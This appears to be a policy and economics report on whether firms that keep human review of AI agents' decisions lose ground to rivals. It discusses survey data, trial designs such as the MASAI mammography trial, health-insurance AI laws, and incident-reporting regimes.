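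Lewis and Rao looked for this pattern in five American industries where a few similar firms dominate, including car rental, airlines and fast food. In most of them, the share of revenue spent on advertising differed between firms by more than a factor of five. Among online brokers with identical gross margins, E*Trade spent 12.63% of its revenue on advertising and Scottrade 8.45%, while TD Ameritrade spent about 1.8%. Lewis and Rao call this "by no means conclusive", and companies can have other good reasons to advertise more or less. But if one of these brokers was making a large mistake, competition had not yet corrected it.

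Much of this also applies to human review. Suppose that the profit margins of retailers with $1 billion in sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In a given year, a retailer that gained $940,000 by removing review would have a higher margin than an otherwise identical rival about 51% of the time. Selection that weak would take decades to drive a firm out of business, and both firms would have replaced their agents many times by then. A software company whose agents write most of its code could gain far more by dropping review, so selection could be much faster there.

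Unlike an advertiser, which sees its spending at once but has to guess at the benefit, a firm that removes review sees the benefit at once and has to guess at the losses. Poor information might therefore push most firms towards removing review, whereas in advertising it might make budgets vary widely. Rare losses also affect a firm whether or not anyone has measured them. Few companies have failed because they bought too many ads, but a fraud can close a retailer and so remove it from the market.

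Lewis and Rao also point out that someone whose bonus depends on the apparent return from advertising will tend to report good news and leave out bad news. The head of an AI project may do the same. They expect large web publishers to gain an advantage as advertising experiments become more common, because only they have enough users to run informative ones. Similarly, a retailer with 50 million refunds a year could learn which ones need a reviewer, while a small shop could only guess. The small shop might then lose ground whether or not it keeps human review, because it can't measure the effect.

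### Believing that rivals are ahead

Managers may remove review because they think competitors have gained by doing so, even if none has. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A rival's board could read that as a warning, although Dorsey could not yet have measured the long-run return on the cuts.

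Following competitors in removing review can make sense for a manager personally, because a manager who keeps review while competitors report savings has to explain the difference every quarter. If every firm removes review and it goes badly, a manager who followed the others will be one of many who made the same decision.

Surveys don't give managers a clear picture of what their rivals are doing. In July 2026, *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking up information. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. A retailer that read only one of these would think it had years to decide or that it was already late, depending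 on which one it read.

Both surveys could be accurate, because their samples and questions differ and an agent that acts on its own may be doing only minor tasks, such as reordering printer paper. Companies are more cautious about important work. Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes alone, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Two companies that sell automation, Workato and Amazon Web Services, sponsored that survey.

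### The VentureBeat surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked more directly about removing review in three surveys during the summer of 2026. It asked whether organisations would let an agent change production systems, the live systems that a company and its customers use, if the changes had passed automated tests but no person had checked them. The June figures below come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the others come from Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026).

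| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | Not reported | 140 |
| *All respondents* | | | |
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents | 34% | Not reported | 27% |
| Building towards it within a year | 33% | Not reported | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | Not reported | 35% |
| *Only organisations that deploy agents* | | | |
| Allow it or are building towards it | Not reported | 75% | 56% |
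| Expect to keep human review | Not reported | 20% | 42% |

The fall from 75% to 56% between July and August is probably too large to be due to chance alone. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations that deploy agents. If the July group was about as large, and both were random samples, the true fall would be between 7 and 31 points.

Each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members who chose to answer, so the samples weren't random and no organisation is known to have changed its position. Plumb does rule out the larger share of AI buyers in August as the cause of the fall in support for unreviewed changes. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July, but support fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. These buyers were keener on unreviewed changes than other respondents in both months,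 so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure slightly. The July and August samples could still differ in other ways, such as industry.

If opinion did shift that far in a month, market selection can't be the reason. Hardly any firm could have grown, shrunk or closed because of its review policy between July and August, and few could have measured a return. The shift also seems to have been mostly in plans. Between June and August, the share of all respondents who already allowed unreviewed changes fell by 7 points, which could be chance in samples of this size. The share building towards allowing them fell by 13 points, and the share ruling them out rose by 13.

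Beliefs had moved just as quickly in the other direction a month earlier. In June, 5% of respondents fully trusted automated tests of their agents, and by July that share had nearly tripled, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. There was no sign that the tests had improved, as the share of organisations where an agent had passed the tests and then failed a customer stayed at just under half.

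The same summary reports that organisations with such failures were moving towards autonomy faster than the others. The failures needn't have caused this, because a company that uses agents heavily will have more failures and also more reason to remove review. Plumb reports that 61% of organisations that test their agents had had a failure of this kind by August. If the figure really rose that much in a month, the rise might help explain the new caution, but the change in respondents could also explain it.

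Spending plans changed much less than opinions about autonomy. When asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 26% of respondents chose human review in June, 31% in July and 30% in August. Between 16% and 21% chose automated testing. So in June, at least some organisations were probably planning to let agents make changes alone while spending more on reviewers. They may have been hedging, or they may have wanted to stop checking low-risk changes so that reviewers had more time for the rest.

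## Evidence that could settle the question

Survey answers can move by 19 points in a month, so another survey is unlikely to show whether human review is a competitive handicap. Five kinds of study would give better evidence, ranging from a test on individual refunds, which one firm could finish within months, to a register of whole companies, which would take years but would measure market position directly.

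### Recording what reviewers would have changed

To measure its gain per decision, the refund desk could run a trial in which reviewers check every refund but their decisions take effect for only a random half. For the other half, the agent's decision takes effect, and the software records what the reviewer would have changed. Reviewers work through a single queue and can't tell which half a refund is in.

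Where the agent prevails, the firm sees what happens in each case that a reviewer would have stopped. It can add up the losses on those cases without estimating the error rate and the catch rate separately. In the half where reviewers prevail, the firm sees what happens in cases that the agent would have stopped. A lender, for example, would learn whether borrowers repay loans that the agent would have refused but an officer granted.

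Suppose the trial covers 100,000 refunds and the agent's decision stands in 50,000 of them. Reviewers would have correctly stopped about 600 of those 50,000, so the firm loses $48,000, or $0.96 for each of the 50,000. Chance would move that estimate by only about $0.08 either way. For a firm that still reviews everything, the $48,000 is the trial's main cost. A firm that has already removed review would lose that money with or without the trial, but would have to pay $150,000 for reviewers' time.

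Radiologists have run a similar test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists and an AI system assessed the same mammograms, but the AI never decided alone. The AI's assessments alone identified 0.98 times as many cancers as those of two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

When nobody is willing to let the software decide alone, researchers have to estimate what it would have done. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, observed staff deciding with and without an algorithm, and modelled the algorithm deciding alone. Staff with the algorithm treated Black children and other children more equally than the algorithm alone would have. They also seemed to reduce health disparities more, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A retailer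 can let the software decide refunds alone and measure the results directly, since a few hundred mistaken $60 refunds do little harm.

The trial fails if reviewers find out that half their decisions don't count, because people who think their work is pointless will read less carefully. They could find out from one customer who thanks a reviewer for a refund that the reviewer had refused. The trial also leaves the firm with a list of customers whom its own staff thought it had treated wrongly. The firm should pay these customers once it has recorded the result, partly because a court could later demand the list.

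### Removing review at random dates

To learn how customers behave once they know that nobody checks, and what managers do with the staff they no longer need, a firm has to remove review from whole sites. A trial on individual refunds can't show either effect. The firm can make the comparison fair by randomly choosing the date when each site stops review.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a schedule called the stepped double wedge for testing algorithms that advise people. Adapted to a retailer with 12 refund centres, it could look like this:

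| Centres | Number with review in quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that keep review throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 that have no review throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 that drop review one by one | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 that get review back one by one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Six centres have review in every quarter, so a Christmas rush or a recession affects centres both with and without review. Comparing centres that dropped review a year ago with those that dropped it last month shows whether losses grow as customers learn. Centres that get review back show how much skill the reviewers have lost.

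If removing review gains $0.94 per refund, keeping review for half of the 15 months costs the retailer about $590,000 compared with dropping it everywhere at once. How clear the result is depends on how much the centres differ for other reasons. If the average cost per refund varies between centres with a standard deviation of $0.40, a comparison of six centres with six others has a standard error of $0.23, and a $0.94 gain is easy to detect. If the standard deviation is $1.50, the standard error is $0.87, and a gain of that size could be due to chance. Several quarters of data help, but not much if the same centres are expensive every quarter for reasons unrelated to review.

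Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge a similar trade-off. Splitting people into two fixed groups can give a more precise estimate of the overall effect with the same number of people, but it can't separate the immediate effect from what changes with experience. A retailer that only wants to know whether to drop review might reasonably prefer the simpler split.

The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of upcoming changes, and that people in one group don't affect decisions in another. All three assumptions could fail here. The agent will probably change within 15 months, so the retailer should at least install each new version everywhere on the same day. Reviewers who learn that their centre will drop review in June may leave in April. Fraudsters may send their claims to whichever centre has stopped checking,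 which would make removing review from one centre look more dangerous than removing it from all of them.

### Comparing cases on either side of a limit

Some firms already have useful data without a trial. If the refund desk pays claims up to $200 automatically and sends larger ones to a person, claims for $195 and $205 are probably much alike except that someone checked the larger ones. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. The firm estimates

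loss prevented by review = average loss just below the limit − average loss just above it.

Suppose 10,000 refunds a year fall within $10 of the limit on each side, and an uncaught error there costs about $200. With the usual error and catch rates, the average loss is $4.00 below the limit and $1.60 above it, so review prevents a loss of $2.40 per refund, with a margin of error of about $0.65. Review costs $1.90 per refund, so the firm could be sure that review prevents losses but not quite sure that it saves more than it costs.

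The comparison would require auditors to judge all 20,000 refunds again by the same standard, since nobody logs the errors below the limit. At the reviewers' rate, this would cost only about $30,000.

The result also applies only near the limit, so it gives little idea of what a reviewer is worth on a $20 or $2,000 refund. Raising the limit to $300 for a random half of customers would extend the evidence somewhat.

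The comparison fails when people know the limit. A dishonest customer who has heard that claims under $200 skip review will claim $199, which makes claims just below the limit worse than those just above it for reasons unrelated to the effect of review. The firm can check for this by counting claims on each side, since an excess just below the limit is a warning. In retail, though, honest claims also cluster there because so many products cost $199, so a limit such as $187 would be more informative. The comparison also requires that no other rule, such as requiring a signature on delivery, starts at the same value.

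### SB 1120 as a natural experiment

A study inside one retailer can't show what review costs an industry. Laws that impose human review on some firms and not others might, and health insurance in the United States has several. Researchers would compare how the two groups change:

effect of the law = change at insurers it covers − change at insurers it doesn't cover.

If a law requires some insurers to add human review, and their profits then fall relative to those of other insurers, the size of the fall is an estimate of what removing review would be worth.

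California's SB 1120, one of the oldest of these laws, took effect in January 2025. It prohibits a health plan's AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. The prohibition doesn't cover approvals, so an insurer can still automate most of its simple cases.

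No published study appears to have measured the law's effect on insurers' costs, denials or profits. Such a study might find little, partly because California already reserved these denials for licensed professionals, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis written before the final vote. The analysis also records that three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a professional's final approval. The associations presumably expected the requirement to cost insurers money, or at least to prevent savings later.

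SB 1120 could also change who signs decisions without changing how carefully anyone reviews them. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, told KFF Health News (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*) that most of the state laws he had seen require a person to approve the AI's decision but don't specify how much review is enough. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that an AI-written summary may suggest an answer to reviewers before they open the file. If reviewers approve nearly all of the AI's decisions, a study of SB 1120 would measure only the cost of having a person sign off.

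Private employers' self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself, are a plausible comparison group because federal law generally exempts them from state insurance laws. They cover most workers with employer insurance, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). But insurers often administer these plans too. An insurer that sets up human review for the Californians it insures may use the same staff and software for everyone, and the comparison would then show no effect even if the law was expensive.

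Other rules weaken the contrast further. Private Medicare plans must have a health professional review denials based on medical necessity, and many insurers voluntarily promised something similar in 2025. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI companies to help decide whether to approve certain services in six states. But it also adds an approval step to a programme that had mostly done without one, so its results would combine the effect of the step with the effect of the AI.

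Data is another obstacle. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* explains that the federal figures on denied claims leave out state-run marketplaces, and California runs its own. The figures also leave out group plans, so they can't be used for the comparison with self-insured plans. Denial rates also change a lot for other reasons. The share of insurers that denied at least 30% of in-network claims fell from 17% in 2023 to 3% in 2024.

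A study of several states would probably work better than one of California alone. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025. Washington's took effect on June 11, 2026, and Utah's follows on January 1, 2027, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. Iowa's took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it lets AI handle the first review of a request but does not let AI be the sole basis for a denial. A researcher could check whether insurers' costs rise in each state when its law begins, although these dates are not random. Arizona, Nebraska and Texas also use the federal marketplace, so their denials do appear in the federal figures.

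The newest laws will provide better data. Washington requires annual reporting on denials made with the help of AI, and Utah will make insurers publish their approval and denial statistics. Mello and colleagues want regulators everywhere to collect data that would let researchers see how AI affects these decisions. Any study should report patients' outcomes alongside profits, because an insurer can profit from a wrongful denial that nobody appeals.

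### Following a register of firms

Even an accurate measure of a firm's return to removing human review doesn't show that rivals that keep it suffer. To observe that harm directly, researchers would have to enrol firms before most have decided whether to keep review, then follow all of them for at least five years. Each quarter, firms would report how many decisions their AI systems made, what share a person checked first, and how many the reviewers changed. Researchers would also record profit, market share and closures, and would keep firms in the analysis even if they closed, restored review or left the register.

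Researchers should publish their analysis plan before the results arrive. One precedent is the trial of AI interviewers, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, which Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered on March 6, 2025, two days before it began. They uploaded their analysis plan the next day and a corrected plan later that month. The registry lists both, so anyone can see that the plan changed.

A register of 1,000 firms could detect a large risk but not a small one. Suppose half the firms keep review, and 5% of those close each year. If removing review raises closures to 9% a year, 62% of the firms without it survive five years, compared with 77% of the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If removing review raises closures only to 6%, 73% of the firms without it survive, and researchers would need about 2,100 firms in each group to be reasonably confident of the difference.

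Following 1,000 firms for five years, at $2,000 per firm each year, would cost $10 million. That is a lot for an academic study, but not for a government deciding whether to regulate a whole economy.

The main problem is that firms would choose whether to keep review. To get around this, researchers could offer a random half of the firms free reviewers for two years. If the offer makes more of them keep review, comparing all the firms that got it with all those that didn't gives a fair estimate of the offer's effect. The register could also run out of firms that keep review, much as METR's experiment ran short of developers willing to work without AI. Firms in trouble may stop answering questionnaires, so researchers should get data on closures and accounts from public records wherever possible.

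### How the MASAI trial measured a rare, late outcome

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden shows what is needed to test a reduction in human review when mistakes are rare and take years to appear. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening. In the trial, an AI system estimated the cancer risk from each mammogram, then one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

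The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They include the cancers that a second reader might have caught. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with two readers, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

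*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
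| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The screening detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That analysis also found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

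The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the new method passed. The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If both groups had had 93, the interval would have reached about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show that the new method was acceptable, despite equal results and more than 100,000 women.

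Even the easier question of whether AI-supported reading finds more cancers was still open after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that AI-supported reading had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the comparison group, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers could say then that detection hadn't fallen, but it was too early to know about interval cancers.

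MASAI did not test removing review, since a radiologist still read every image. It also removed a second reader at the same time as it gave the remaining one AI marks, so the marks may have offset losses from removing the second reader. A firm that installs a better agent on the day it dismisses its reviewers can't separate the two effects either.

### Why firms would struggle to repeat it

The trial was feasible partly because its outcome gets recorded without a special search. A woman with an interval cancer eventually sees a doctor, whether or not anyone at the screening unit suspects a mistake. Overpaid customers don't come forward, so a retailer running a similar trial would have to search for missed overpayments equally thoroughly in both groups.

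Follow-up is also easier in a public programme than in a firm. Sweden invites most women back within two years and records their diagnoses wherever they are treated. A retailer cannot track customers who shop elsewhere, and a lender cannot track applicants it refuses.

The refund desk has enough volume, since it makes as many decisions in 39 days as there were women in the trial. The Zhejiang lender, with 18,490 loans in its 2024 sample, would need nearly six years to reach that number, and its AI system would have changed several times by then. Even the refund desk is much too small to measure losses like the $20 million fraud, because it would need about 1.9 billion unreviewed refunds to record 93 of them.

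Firms, unlike hospitals, can calculate a margin from their own costs. At the refund desk, dropping a $1.90 review saves money as long as it adds fewer than 2.4 errors of $80 each per 100 refunds. The uncaught error rate could therefore rise from 0.8% to almost 3.2%, about four times as high, and testing such a wide margin takes a far smaller trial than testing a 20% margin.

Incentives may be the hardest obstacle to getting this evidence. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government paid for MASAI and wanted the answer to be public. A retailer has good reason to hide a large gain from competitors, and may worry about what customers and lawyers would do with a report of a large loss. A trade association could share the cost and publish only combined results, but its members would have to be willing to keep paying for review while they waited.

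### Pooling losses that are too rare for a trial

By the rule of three, the refund desk would need about 64 million decisions without a $20 million loss before it could call the risk acceptable. Sixty-four similar retailers could record that many decisions in a year if they shared their data, though they would learn much less if they all used the same model.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents that combines public cases with their customers' private ones. They point to CyberAcuView, which insurers use to pool data on cyberattacks. They also want the government to make companies disclose severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest. Their models for collecting and using such reports include systems from medicine and aviation.

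The Closed Claims Project began in the 1980s, when American anaesthetists started reading insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. They found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't breathing properly, and that better monitoring could have prevented much of this harm. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. Better monitors were already being introduced, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the claims data.

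NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Because NASA doesn't enforce the rules, people can report to it more freely than to the regulator.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
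|---|---|---|
| Closed Claims Project | The injury, its apparent cause, the quality of care and the payment | Patients who never claimed, and the number of operations |
| NASA's reporting system | Mistakes, near misses and hazards, in the reporter's own words | Events that nobody reported, and the number of flights |
| Shared insurance database, as proposed | Customers' incidents, together with public cases | Uninsured firms, and losses too small to claim |
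| Mandatory reports | Severe incidents that meet a legal definition | Anything below the legal threshold |

These sources are good at showing how things go wrong. They can't show how often, because

number of reports = number of decisions × incidents per decision × share of incidents reported.

Reports of agent fraud can double from 20 to 40 in a year even as the risk per decision halves. This happens if agents make four times as many decisions and people report the same share of incidents. It also happens if use stays the same but the share reported rises from 10% to 40%, because the true number of incidents then falls from 200 to 100.

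Measuring the return to removing review would require a database of losses that also counts how many decisions were reviewed and how many were not. Suppose it lists 30 large losses from unreviewed agents and 10 from reviewed ones. If 90% of all decisions are unreviewed, the loss rate is three times as high for reviewed decisions. That could be because firms tend to keep reviewers for the most dangerous cases, so the database would also have to record the type of each decision.

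Insurers are well placed to supply the missing figures. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with AI developers to track how much each customer uses the models, and require a technical investigation before paying a major claim. If every investigation also recorded whether a person had approved the action, researchers could start to estimate how much review reduces large losses. This would cost far less than any of the trials.

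### Reporting duties in late 2026

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but mostly from the companies that develop powerful models.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Model developers | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
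| Washington's SB 5395 | In force since June 2026 | Health insurers | Annual figures on denials made with AI's help |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of those systems | Serious incidents |

Europe's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering ordinary business decisions, because they include some uses of AI in hiring and lending. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the main requirements, originally due in August 2026, now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The duty to report serious incidents with such systems will probably have little effect before those dates.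 The same reform will send some serious incident reports to the EU's central AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could eventually make the reports easier to combine.

New York opened a registration website for developers in November, but its law isn't yet in force. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the state's public records law won't apply to the reports. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

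Even incidents at the developers can fall outside these laws. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

None of these rules would require a retailer to report that its AI refund agent had paid fraudsters $20 million. Washington's insurance law is the most useful for measuring human review because it requires companies that use AI to report figures regularly, rather than requiring developers to report disasters.

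### Results to agree on in advance

MASAI's margin was useful because the researchers chose it before they knew the results. People who disagree about human review could likewise decide in advance how large a return would matter to competition. One reasonable choice is 1% of sales, after subtracting rare losses and late costs. If the whole confidence interval for the return lies above 1%, removing review is worth enough to affect which firms grow. If the whole interval lies below 1%, the return is too small to matter much, even if it is positive. If the interval includes 1%, the study hasn't settled the question.

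Keeping human review is a handicap only if the firms that keep it lose combined market share over five years, for instance from 50% to 45%, with closed firms counted as zero. A large return from removing review isn't sufficient evidence, because rivals might copy the change without any firm losing share. A loss of share would be a handicap even if removing review turned out to be unprofitable.

Arithmetic can sometimes rule out a competitive handicap from human review before anyone runs a trial. If the retailer has $1 billion in sales, it spends only 0.19% of that on refund review, so dropping review can't give a rival much of an advantage unless review also drives customers away. Checking every large payment is also cheap because there are few of them. Code review can cost much more. If developers' pay is 30% of a company's sales and they spend 10–15% of their time reviewing code, review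 costs 3–4.5% of sales before counting any delay.

In the table, a result in the "handicap" column counts only if firms with review also lose market share as described above.

| Type of decision | Best evidence | Would show a handicap | Would show no handicap | Would leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent, such as refunds | Recording what reviewers would change, then random dates across sites | Return above 1% of sales, including customers won or lost | Review and the delay it causes cost less than 1% of sales in total | The interval includes 1%, or the trial had no way to find overpayments |
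| Slow to show results, such as loans | Random assignment, with at least three years of follow-up | Return above 1% of sales after defaults, counting refused applicants | Return below 1% once most loans have ended | The trial stops while many loans are still running |
| Frequent, with a small chance of disaster, such as changes to live software | Random dates across teams, plus pooled losses with usage figures | Return above 1% even at the highest plausible rate of disasters | Return below 1% even at the lowest plausible rate | No disasters yet, but too few independent systems to rule them out |
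| Few and irreversible, such as large payments | The total cost of review, including delay | Review costs more than 1% of sales and pooled data show that it prevents less than it costs | Review costs less than 1% of sales | Delays lose business that nobody has measured |
| Reserved for people by law, such as health insurance denials | Staggered state laws and exempt plans | Insurers that had to add real review lose more than 1% of sales | They add real review and lose less than 1% | The laws change who signs but not how carefully anyone reads |
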